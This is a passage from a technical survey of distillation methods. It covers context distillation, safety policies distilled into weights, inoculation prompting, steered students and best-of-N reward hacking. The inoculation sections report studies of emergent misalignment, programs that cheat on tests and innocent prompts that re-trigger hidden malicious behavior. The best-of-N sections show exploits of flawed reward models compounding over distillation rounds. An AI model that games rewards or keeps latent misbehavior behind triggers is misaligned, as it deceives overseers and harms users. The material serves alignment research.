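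Adding a second loss term that trains the student to match the teacher when the student also has the prompt did badly as a remedy in their test. Accuracy with the prompt fell to about 66% early in training before recovering, and accuracy without it improved more slowly than with any other method they tried. Where a teacher has several good answers, the student can settle on one with the prompt and another without it, and still come close to the teacher both times.

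Their own repair compares the student with itself:

new loss = old loss + β × KL( student(· | x) ‖ student(· | x, c) )

The added term changes only the student's behavior with the prompt and treats its behavior without the prompt as a fixed target. The weight β was usually 0.5. The repair reuses text the student has already written, so it needs only one extra evaluation per training step. Harm fell in 12 of the 14 configurations, and by 7.2 percentage points on average. For Qwen3-1.7B on Sokoban, it fell from 35.7% to 2.4%.

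The repair did more harm than good for the student in the last row of the table. That student still benefited from the hints, and training it to behave as if they were absent cut its win rate with hints from 86.5% to 70.1%, while raising its win rate without hints by only about a percentage point. Wang and colleagues suggest adapting the repair to how much of the prompt the student has absorbed. They trained each configuration only once, so the smaller differences may be chance.

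### Safety rules as the distilled prompt

Chatbot developers have used context distillation for safety since at least 2022. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model answered a harmful request, then criticized and revised its answer according to a written principle. Anthropic trained a model on the original request and the revised answer, without the principle. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta prefixed hostile requests with a short instruction to be safe and responsible, then trained the model to give the resulting answers without the instruction. The instruction made some answers worse, so Meta kept a new answer only if a reward model scored it higher than the old one.

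In both cases the student learns what to answer but sees little of why. Deliberative alignment, introduced by OpenAI researchers, also distills the reasoning. As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the approach, each request falls into a safety category with its own written policy. A reasoning model that has the policy works out how it applies and then answers. The student trains on the request, reasoning and answer, and has to learn both to identify the relevant policy and to apply it. The teacher can be the same model or a stronger one, and in that paper's tests, larger teachers gave safer responses. However, the paper's subtitle attributes unsafe behavior to the base model, meaning the student before this training, so distilled reasoning evidently does not overwrite all of the base model's behavior.

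When a student model writes out the rule it is following, a developer has something to check, which a bare refusal doesn't provide. But the model writes the version of the rule it learned in training, so correcting the original document doesn't change that version until someone retrains the model.

### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes a developer wants a behavior to depend on the prompt. Training data often contain both useful and harmful behavior. For example, a collection of working programs may include some that cheat on their tests. In inoculation prompting, which two groups introduced in October 2025, developers train the model with an instruction to produce the harmful behavior, then remove the instruction after training.

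Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on mathematics answers that they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered any question in capitalized Spanish. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model later answered ordinary questions in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

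They then studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" removed almost all of the general malice. The model still wrote insecure code without the prompt, so the instruction had suppressed only the trait it described.

Tan and colleagues explain this by how surprising the training answers are to the model, much as in the French example above. If the prompt already makes the model expect Spanish, training on Spanish answers teaches it little. Their best evidence comes from an invented association. They first taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and that "Alice" writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as naming the language did. "You are Alice" worked less well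 against capitals, which their explanation doesn't account for.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model only on programs that cheat by returning the one value that the visible test expects. After training with two of the four prompts that asked for this cheating, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before. It apparently learned the form of a good reply from the examples without adopting cheating as its normal behavior. Across their experiments, prompts that brought out more of the bad behavior before training were usually better at preventing the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The effect of wording can still be hard to predict. Training with "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's habit of agreeing with users' wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made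 the reduction much smaller.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study which reported that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a company's production reinforcement learning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) identifies the company as Anthropic. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training text, usually with the inoculation prompt in view. When it is, the setup is the same as prompted training, except that the developer wants the dependence on the prompt that Lu and colleagues wanted to avoid. One drawback is that the prompt may lead the model to try bad strategies it would not otherwise have found.

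### How inoculated behavior returns

The unwanted behavior is still in the weights after the prompt is removed. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful medical, legal, financial, security and sports advice with a malicious-assistant prompt. Without a prompt, 1.2% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 48.1% when the malicious prompt was restored.

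That prompt is an explicit request for malice, so some of the increase may come from the model following instructions. Innocent prompts that bring the behavior back are more worrying. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could make an inoculated model malicious. Dubiński and colleagues found the same effect with several training sets, including one made up of obvious lies. Prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt triggered misalignment even when they were harmless or had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning, but neither change removed it.

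Similar wording is only a rough guide to which prompts trigger the unwanted behavior. Kwon and colleagues measured how closely the model's internal activations under each new prompt matched its activations during inoculated training. In the smaller of their two models, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, against 0.67 for the similarity of the texts. In a second experiment, with capital letters as the unwanted behavior, the correlations were 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for text. A developer could use such measurements to search for triggers before release, although a correlation doesn't show that the activations cause the behavior.

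Several groups have tried to make the return less likely:

- *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the English label for the trait with an invented token, so that users can't type it. After inoculation with an ordinary label, typing that label made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned. With the invented token, the figure was at most 8%. One of the three model families lost part of the behavior that the training was meant to teach.
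- *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the prompt only to examples that show the trait. The result depends on what the clean examples get. In an experiment where the unwanted trait was a poetic style, giving them all the same neutral prompt let more of the style through than inoculating everything did, and varied prompts let through less than the single neutral one.
- Riché and colleagues do without a prompt. They train an adapter to produce the unwanted trait, attach it during the main training and discard it afterwards. This left far fewer and weaker triggers than a prompt did, but in its basic form the model also learned less of what it was supposed to learn.

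Riché and colleagues also tested a steering vector in place of an inoculation prompt. The vector pushes the model towards the unwanted trait during training, and the developer removes it before release. This can work when an inoculation prompt fails because the model won't follow it. They tested three such cases, including a safety-trained model that refused to produce hate speech on request. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these cases, and the steering vector succeeded in two of them.

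Ordinary features of the training data can also become triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversation. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, under 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. But the rate was 25% when prompts asked for answers in a Python template, which resembled the code examples. To show that a behavior has disappeared without its prompt, researchers therefore need to test many different prompts, including some that look like the training data.

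### Distilling a steering vector on purpose

Context distillation can also use a steering vector instead of a prompt. Most of what researchers know about distilled steering comes from experiments in which the transfer was unwanted, like that of König and colleagues. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (October 2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues deliberately distilled steering into a model to change how readily it decides to act.

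The researchers described a physical situation and a tool to each model, and asked whether using the tool was wise. A very dry room, for example, is two steps from normal. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture brings it to normal and scores +2. An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps makes the room drier and scores −3. "Yes" is correct whenever the score is above zero. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's answers to estimate its threshold, the score at which it answers "yes" half the time. A threshold above zero means the model is biased against acting. They separately measured sensitivity, which is how well a model distinguishes good actions from bad ones.

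The researchers built the vector by averaging the difference between a model's activations when it answered "yes" and when it answered "no". Each student was a copy of the model, trained to match the steered model's answer probabilities on 940 questions, half of the set. They then tested each student on the other half, which shared no situations or tools with the first. The control was a student whose teacher was steered with a random vector of the same length.

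| Student | Threshold before | Threshold after | Change in control | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +2.33 | −2.11 | +0.04 | 60% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.88 | +0.86 | +0.20 | 65% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-12B | +2.17 | +0.30 | −0.11 | 59% | 61% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +3.47 | +0.19 | −0.10 | 59% | 62% |

All four students became more willing to act. The random vector moved the threshold for acting at most a fifth as far, which rules out that any disturbance of the teacher would have had this effect. Gemma's shift fell just short of statistical significance. Qwen3-8B, which had been too reluctant to act, overshot and became too willing by almost as much.

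Sensitivity didn't change significantly in any of the students. This limits how much the method can improve accuracy, because a model that can't distinguish good actions from bad ones gains little from acting more often. When the same models were trained on the correct answers instead, their accuracy rose by 17 to 24 points.

The students had partly learned a bias towards the word "yes". When the researchers asked instead whether using the tool would be a mistake, most of the shift changed sign. To test whether anything else had transferred, they distilled two more students from a teacher that was only biased towards "yes", and compared them with the steered teacher's students on tests without yes-or-no answers, such as choosing whether to call a software tool. The steered teacher's students shifted further towards acting, but for Qwen3-8B the "yes" bias alone produced half to three quarters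 of the shift.

The change also carried over to six outside benchmarks, where every student became more ready to act in every case the researchers could score. Accuracy rose by up to six points where a student had started out too cautious. Where a student had already been too ready to act, accuracy generally fell or stayed about the same, and Mistral-Small-24B lost about ten points on one benchmark.

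### Removing, editing and inspecting an instruction

That last result shows a drawback of fixing a setting in the weights. When Dong and colleagues steered five models towards acting without changing their weights, accuracy fell in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. It fell in only one when they used fifty examples to choose the direction and strength of steering for each benchmark. The steering can be reset for every task, but an ordinary student has one threshold for all of them. *DIAL*, the adjustable form of guidance described earlier, avoids this problem by keeping the strength as an input.

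Prompts are even easier to change, since a company can delete a bad rule from its chatbot's instructions. Once the rule is in the weights, the company has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier copy. Giving the student a corrected prompt instead is risky, because Wang and colleagues found that distillation can make a model worse at using the prompt it learned from. Their repair might not help, because it trains the student to behave as if that prompt were absent. The student may then also respond less to an edited version.

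Anyone with access to a prompt can read it, but after distillation the weights don't contain the instruction in readable form. Developers sometimes want this because users can't extract a distilled prompt from the chatbot. However, auditors can't read it either, so they have to infer the rule from the model's behavior, which may change under a prompt that nobody tried. If the developer keeps the original prompt, it will show auditors what the student model was meant to learn, though not how much of it the model did learn.

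A developer can keep some of this control by putting the change in an adapter, as Dong and colleagues did. Detaching the adapter restores the original model exactly, as deleting a prompt would. But it removes everything the adapter has learned, so a developer can't remove a single rule this way.

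## What does a model learn from best-of-N selection?

A student distilled from best-of-N learns to give, in a single draw, the kind of answer the reward model would have picked out of many. This includes answers the reward model overrates, which become more common as N grows. An operator who notices this problem in a best-of-N system can lower N immediately, but a student has N trained into its weights, and each further round of distillation multiplies N. Real students fit this description only roughly, because training can lose some of the effects of selection and introduce new faults.

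### The distribution that selection produces

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are ordinary, 20% are good, and 10% exploit a flaw in the reward model, perhaps by citing impressive sources that don't exist. The reward model scores ordinary answers lowest, good answers higher, and answers that exploit the flaw highest.

Best-of-N returns an ordinary answer only if all N draws are ordinary, which has probability 0.7^N. It avoids the exploit only if no draw is an exploit, which has probability 0.9^N. The probability of a good answer is therefore 0.9^N − 0.7^N.

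The same reasoning works for any set of answers without tied scores. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw from the base policy scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of N draws scores no higher than y with probability F(y)^N and strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^N, so

π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

| N | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Distance from base (KL) | Upper bound on distance |
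|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 24% | 42% | 34% | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.3% | 18% | 81% | 1.67 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 2.29 | 3.17 |

Good answers are most common at N = 5. By N = 16 they are rarer than without selection, even though the average reward rises throughout.

The last column is ln N − (N−1)/N, an upper bound on the KL divergence between best-of-N and the base policy. Researchers long used this formula as the exact value, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only a bound. It is close to the true divergence when each answer is so improbable that N draws rarely repeat one, as with long texts. It can be far off when there are only three possible answers, as here, where the true divergence cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30, while the bound grows without limit as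 N increases.

Researchers care about this distance from the base model because a model that has moved less has probably kept more of its other abilities. Best-of-N is close to optimal for the distance it moves the model. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) compared it with the best possible reweighting of the model's answers at the same distance. The best reweighting won against the base model less than one percentage point more often than best-of-N did. But wins are measured by the reward, so answers that exploit a flawed reward also count as wins.

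A student that perfectly reproduces the N = 16 system gives the exploit 81% of the time in a single draw. Reducing N to 4 would lower the original system's exploit rate to 34%, but the student's rate can't be lowered this way because its single draws don't depend on an adjustable N.

### Rounds of selection multiply

If the developer distills best-of-4 perfectly and then applies best-of-4 to the student, the result is the same as applying best-of-16 to the original model. The student gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.7⁴, so four draws are all ordinary with probability (0.7⁴)⁴, or 0.7¹⁶. Likewise, the chance of avoiding the exploit is 0.9¹⁶. A third round of best-of-4 would bring exploits to 99.9%.

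*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that M rounds of distilling best-of-N are equivalent to one round of distilling best-of-N^M. Three rounds with four draws each therefore match one round with 64, which makes repetition attractive. Similarly, running best-of-4 on a student distilled from best-of-4 is equivalent to running best-of-16 on the original model. The equivalence holds only if every student reproduces its best-of-N target exactly and the reward model ranks answers the same way each time. A developer could interrupt an exploit's growth by correcting the reward model between rounds, and an exploit that appears in 34% of answers is at least easier to notice than one that appears in 10%.

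### Three ways to train the student

The simplest method is to fine-tune the student on the winning answers, which minimizes forward KL. With unlimited data, this would reproduce best-of-N exactly, but Gui and colleagues saw only a marginal improvement. Three methods from 2024 train the student with more information than the winning answers alone.

BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, draws eight answers per prompt and uses the best and the worst. One part of the loss makes the best answer more likely. The other part widens the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities by the amount that best-of-N would on average, which is (N−1) × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(N−1)), or about 18 for N = 8. The second part fails when used alone, because the student can widen the gap by making both answers less likely, and it then drifts towards very long answers. In tests on dialogue and summarization, the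 combined method barely changed the length of answers. Other methods with similar win rates nearly doubled it in some cases, and the estimated KL often didn't reflect the change.

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) uses reverse KL. The student writes an answer, and its reward depends on the share of the base model's answers that score lower. The paper estimates that share in advance from a few hundred draws. N is a number in the loss, so raising it requires no extra sampling. The paper compares four training methods, each at many settings, on writing positive film reviews. Half of the results that no other result beat on both reward and distance from the base model came from the variational method. Best-of-N itself, without distillation, still did better than any student.

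BOND combines forward and reverse KL and repeats the distillation throughout training. In its practical version, the teacher is best-of-2 sampling from a slowly updated copy of the student. The student learns from the better of the copy's two answers and receives a penalty when its own answer scores below both. On Gemma 7B, this earned more reward at a given distance from the starting model than ordinary reinforcement learning did at any of four settings. Google then used the method for its Gemma 1.1 models.

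Sessa and colleagues link BOND to iterated amplification and say one advantage is that developers don't have to choose N in advance. Models distilled from a fixed N eventually stop improving, whereas a model trained with BOND keeps gaining reward. But its effective N grows for as long as training runs, and Sessa and colleagues warn that if N gets too large, the model eventually overfits the reward model. The developer therefore still has to decide when to stop training.

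These experiments were not well suited to finding inherited flaws. Gui and colleagues treated their reward model as the ground truth, so by definition it could not be wrong. Amini and colleagues scored the film reviews with the same classifier they had used to train the students, but judged summaries with a separate, larger reward model.

### What later students learned

No study seems to have measured reward hacking in a best-of-N system and then again in a student distilled from it. The closest is *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026), which works on Ash, a mental-health chatbot. The reward is a weighted sum of 26 predictions about the user, such as whether the user will agree with the chatbot or disengage. Some weights are positive and others are negative. Best-of-N keeps the reply with the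 highest total.

Zhu and colleagues distilled this selection into a 70-billion-parameter model by training it on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring replies. They tried several losses and had each resulting model talk to simulated users. A separate model predicted from each conversation whether the user would come back.

Students whose loss tied them to the original model scored higher on predicted return than the selection system, while a student fine-tuned only on winning replies scored lower. The effects on users' behavior transferred less well. Selection made users agree with the chatbot more often, which the reward favored, but every student that changed the rate of agreement lowered it. The reward also penalized user disengagement, yet disengagement rose in every student tied to the original model.

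One student scored well on predicted return even though its replies had collapsed into a repeated filler token. It was trained with the IPO loss, which is nearly the same as the half of BoNBoN that drifts when used alone. The collapse probably didn't come from the teacher, because best-of-N selection can only return replies that the base model writes, while training can push a student towards text the base model would almost never produce.

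Zhu and colleagues also trained a model by on-policy reinforcement learning on the same reward. Its replies grew from 116 words to 253 without adding much content. They conclude that a reward can be safe for choosing between existing replies but unsafe as a training target. In a test with real users, a distilled version of the company's own model did improve retention.

Results from control tasks, where a policy chooses movements instead of words, are mostly worse. In *FASTER* (2026), a policy trained to imitate the best-of-N action did substantially worse than a method that kept selecting among candidates. *FASTER* attributes this to the scorer, which was still learning, so the actions the policy had to imitate kept changing. *Generative Value Classifier* (2026) replaced selection with a policy trained directly to raise the score. On a set of puzzles, this policy peaked at about 30% success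 and then declined, while best-of-N kept improving to 40%. On one of the robot tasks, the policy eventually matched best-of-N at 96%.

*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) and *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describe another approach, which keeps best-of-N at run time and trains the model to suit it. The operator can still change N. But the training rewards rare high scores and doesn't penalize the other draws for failing, so a single answer from the model may be poor. This approach also doesn't avoid the reward model's flaws. In *Compute Aligned Training* (2026), an answer's weight in training is N × q^(N−1), where q is the share of the model's answers that score lower. With this weighting, each exploit in the running example would get 43 times the weight of each good answer at N = 16.

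### Selection overfits its reward model

In the example, good answers become more common and then rarer as N grows. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as N grows. It may instead rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise, so reward hacking isn't certain. But if quality has risen and then started to fall, drawing more answers won't raise it again. In their experiments, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which they used as the measure of true quality. With some of the small models, quality by that measure rose and then fell.

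*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied reward hacking with a simulated robot arm. At each decision, a model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier simulated each sequence and picked the one with the best simulated outcome. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the verifier, for example by making the simulated arm respond too strongly.

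Across 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with the flawed verifiers and to 49.8% with an accurate one. So selection helped on average despite the verifiers' errors, but it made results worse in some tasks. In one group of tasks involving human safety, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% between 30 and 75 candidates, and the share of runs with a safety violation rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers chose this group because it showed the decline clearly.

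Rejecting every candidate that the verifier predicted to be unsafe did not stop unsafe candidates from winning. When this rule was applied to saved decisions from runs with noise in the predicted object positions, the number of decisions in which the winner was actually unsafe rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. With more candidates, there were more unsafe movements that the verifier predicted to be safe.

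### Which remedies a student can learn

One remedy is to select less sharply. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) picks a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores. In the notation of Khalaf and colleagues, the probability of each candidate is proportional to exp(λ × reward), so λ = 0 gives the base policy and a large λ approaches ordinary best-of-N. In one of their experiments, the reward model was wrong only about the answers it scored in its top 5%. A well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached roughly 50. The gains were smaller for the robot arm, where the best softening at N = 75 raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% for one type of error and from 44.5% to 45.8% for another.

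Softening selection still leaves exploits ranked above good answers, so it can't favor good answers over exploits. Any rule that makes higher-scoring answers more likely to be selected will increase the exploits' share by a larger factor than the good answers' share. For instance, best-of-4 makes good answers 2.1 times as common and exploits 3.4 times as common.

Pessimistic scoring does change the ranking, by subtracting a penalty when the reward model is probably out of its depth. Some methods measure this by the disagreement among several reward models. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, and its error serves as the penalty. They trained it only on answers to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), then tested it on harder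 mathematics and on general reasoning as well. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Benchmark | Reward only, best N | Reward only, N = 512 | With penalty, best N | With penalty, N = 512 | Penalty only, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

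The penalty helped on all three benchmarks. On the two harder ones, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked even better at N = 512.

A penalty has to catch nearly all exploits if N is large. In the running example at N = 16, moving every exploit to the bottom of the ranking would make 97% of the selected answers good. If the penalty caught only half of the exploits, 56% of the selected answers would still be exploits.

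In principle, a developer can distill either remedy by scoring the answers in advance and training the student only on the selected ones. Whether students keep the benefit seems untested. The developer still needs the scores at run time to check new answers and to adjust the selection to the situation. The penalty can flag an odd answer that nobody anticipated, but a student that drifts into odd text has no such check. Khattar and colleagues found that the best degree of softening depends on the type of verifier error, whereas a student learns only one degree.

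A developer needs true scores to choose N well, but only before training. Khalaf and colleagues' procedure, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers that a better judge has scored and calculates the N or λ at which true quality peaks. In the example, it would choose N = 5 if only good answers count. That choice is valid for only one round, because a second round at N = 5 would amount to N = 25 and bring exploits to 93%. The developer therefore has to recalibrate on each new student. In the example, recalibrating after the first round would show that any further selection makes the answers worse.

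## How much of search and step-by-step reasoning can a single policy absorb?

A single policy can absorb much of the skill that search or written reasoning adds, and nearly all of it in some video games, but a large gap remains in Go, chess and hard mathematics. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each output, while search and reasoning can run longer on harder problems. A policy also can't absorb the guarantee provided by a program that checks every output and rejects the bad ones. A policy trained on the outputs that pass will usually produce good ones, but it can still produce bad ones.

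### How tree search chooses a move

Best-of-N compares finished answers. Tree search rates a move by looking at positions it could lead to. Go has far too many of these to examine, so Monte Carlo tree search concentrates on the promising ones. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the version in DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero. Its network has two outputs: a policy for choosing moves and an estimate of the player's chance of winning, called the value. For each move in its training games, the program ran 1,600 simulations, each with three steps:

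1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in its tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier simulations that tried it.
2. When it reaches a position that is new to the tree, it runs the network once to get move probabilities and a value.
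3. It adds this value to the averages of all the moves that led there.

Suppose the policy gives move A 60%, move B 30% and move C 10%. Early simulations mostly try A because its bonus is largest. If the positions after A turn out to be bad, A's average falls and the program tries B more often. The final counts might be 320 for A, 1,200 for B and 80 for C, which the program converts into probabilities of 20%, 75% and 5%.

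### Expert iteration

The new probabilities are usually better than the policy's original ones, so they make good training targets. The network learns to predict these probabilities (20%, 75% and 5% for this position) and the winner of the game. The next search starts from a better policy and better values, and its results become the next targets. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) calls this loop expert iteration, with the search as the expert and the network as its apprentice.

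Repeated best-of-N also builds on earlier rounds, but it compounds the flaws of its reward model. In Go, the rules decide who won, so every round of training includes a result that doesn't depend on the network's judgment. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and overtook all earlier versions of AlphaGo after 29 million games against itself.

### What the network could do alone

Silver and colleagues rated the finished program on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The program reached 5,185 with search, while the network alone, always playing its most probable move, reached 3,055. Taken literally, that 2,130-point gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. But the network had still absorbed a lot, since its rating was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

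Lan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search*, interpret the gap between the network's strength with and without search as a sign that better training of the policy can't easily replace search. But the search in this comparison starts from the finished network, so it would probably be stronger than the network even if the network had perfectly learned every earlier search. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much was lost in distillation.

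The gap can also shrink during training. Anthony and colleagues studied Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a 9×9 board, tree search beat the network alone by 481 Elo points early in training, 244 about halfway through and 171 at the end. The gap was also larger on a larger board. For networks trained in the style of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, search led by 123 points on 9×9 and 269 on 13×13.

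### Video games leave a smaller gap

A student might fall short because a complicated policy doesn't fit into its weights. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) found little sign of this in Atari games. The teachers were networks that estimated the future points from each action, without any search. The researchers converted these estimates into probabilities concentrated on the best actions and trained students to match them. Across ten games, students a quarter of the teachers' size outscored them on average, and students a fifteenth of the size roughly matched them. A single, larger student that learned all ten games averaged 89.3% of the teachers' scores, but 32% on Space Invaders.

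MuZero, another successor to AlphaGo Zero, does use search, and it learns its own model of how a game responds to moves. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) found that longer searches improved its play much more in Go than in the Atari game Ms. Pacman. Across 57 Atari games, MuZero did well even when it chose actions from the policy alone, and extra search stopped helping at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had internalized the benefits of search, and also that MuZero's model was less accurate for Atari than for Go. If the model was less accurate, the policy alone may have come close to matching search partly because search was less useful in Atari.

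Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed search from different parts of MuZero on eight tasks, including video games, simulated robots, the puzzle game Sokoban and Go on a 9×9 board. On their scale, 0% is an untrained policy and 100% is the full program:

| Where MuZero used search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, apart from looking one step ahead in training | 46.7% |
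| Only to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| During training and in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search remained when researchers switched it off after training. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum), where search during testing helped a lot.

The search used in training could also be shallow. When Hamrick and colleagues limited it to two steps ahead, performance on most tasks hardly changed, and even in Sokoban and Go the resulting policy was reasonably good. Shallow search probably works because the value at the end of the two steps comes from a network that has already learned from earlier searches and their outcomes, so the search takes in more of the future than it would with an untrained network.

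Search might still be worth keeping for unfamiliar situations. Researchers tested this by training MuZero on a few mazes and then giving it new ones. Search with a perfect simulator helped somewhat, but performance leveled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. The search relied on the network's policy and values, which were also less accurate in the new mazes.

### Chess without lookahead

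Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, distilled a much stronger search. They had the engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in positions from ten million human chess games, which gave 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates. It plays by rating each legal move and picking the best, without considering the opponent's replies.

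The student reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was much lower. In a tournament between programs, the ratings were as follows:

| Player | Search? | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 9 million parameters | No | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Student, 270 million parameters | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
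| Stockfish 16, the teacher | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | No | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy only | No | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |

The larger student is 412 points behind its teacher and would be expected to score about 9% against it. Memorization can't explain how well the student did, since only 1.3% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a bigger network would close the gap, but a better design would probably narrow it. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network adapted to chess, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that versions similar in size to theirs play better with less computation. That paper also points out that Ruoss and colleagues aimed to distill a search algorithm rather than build the strongest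 player.

The student's most striking weakness was in finishing games it had almost won. In one game it could force checkmate in three moves but chose a line that needed five. Both moves had the highest possible rating, and on its next turn it might have switched to another plan. It sometimes drew or even lost games it should have won. The training data partly caused this, because Stockfish reports how many moves away a checkmate is, and the researchers had converted all such reports to a 100% chance of winning. Another cause was that the student has no memory of its earlier moves and cannot use search to follow a plan through.

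Repetition caused a similar problem. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the student sees only the current board. The researchers added a program that checks whether the next move would cause such a draw, but the student still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into one. When the student's top five moves all looked almost certain to win, Stockfish chose among them. The published ratings therefore include a little help from search. A chess master who studied the games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which other programs may exploit more often than people do.

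### Reasoning compressed into direct answers

Language models can also search, but more often they improve an answer by writing out intermediate steps. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to distill several such procedures into Llama-2-70B-chat. They had the model run a procedure several times on each unlabeled question, kept the majority answer and discarded the intermediate text. They then trained the same model to give that answer directly.

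In one procedure, the model rewrites the question in more detail before answering it. The researchers tested this on joining the last letters of two words and on working out which side of a coin is up after a series of described flips. Another procedure removes irrelevant or biased text from the question first, and they tested it on trivia questions that included someone's misleading opinion. The control student trained on the model's own direct answers, filtered in the same way. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

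| Task | Direct answer | With procedure | Student | Control student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 | 69.5 |
| Coin flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 | 54.5 |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 | not reported |

The transfer ratio is 1.00 for coin flips and 1.97 for last letters. The last-letters ratio is so high partly because the student was trained on majority answers, which are more reliable than a single run of the procedure. Without this majority filter, the student scored 87.5%. On trivia questions without a misleading opinion, the procedure lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 69.3%, but the student reached 78.6%, so the drop did not carry over.

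A more elaborate procedure for grading answers also transferred, but step-by-step reasoning on complex mathematics did not. This may be because rewriting a question mostly clarifies its meaning. Adding "Flip means reverse" and a request for a yes-or-no answer raised the original model's accuracy on coin flips from 56% to 67%. The model can learn such a clarification once and apply it to every question of the same kind, while each mathematics problem needs a new calculation. Yu and colleagues also cite work in which gradually removing the reasoning steps during training helped a great deal, but the models still did worse than with written reasoning.

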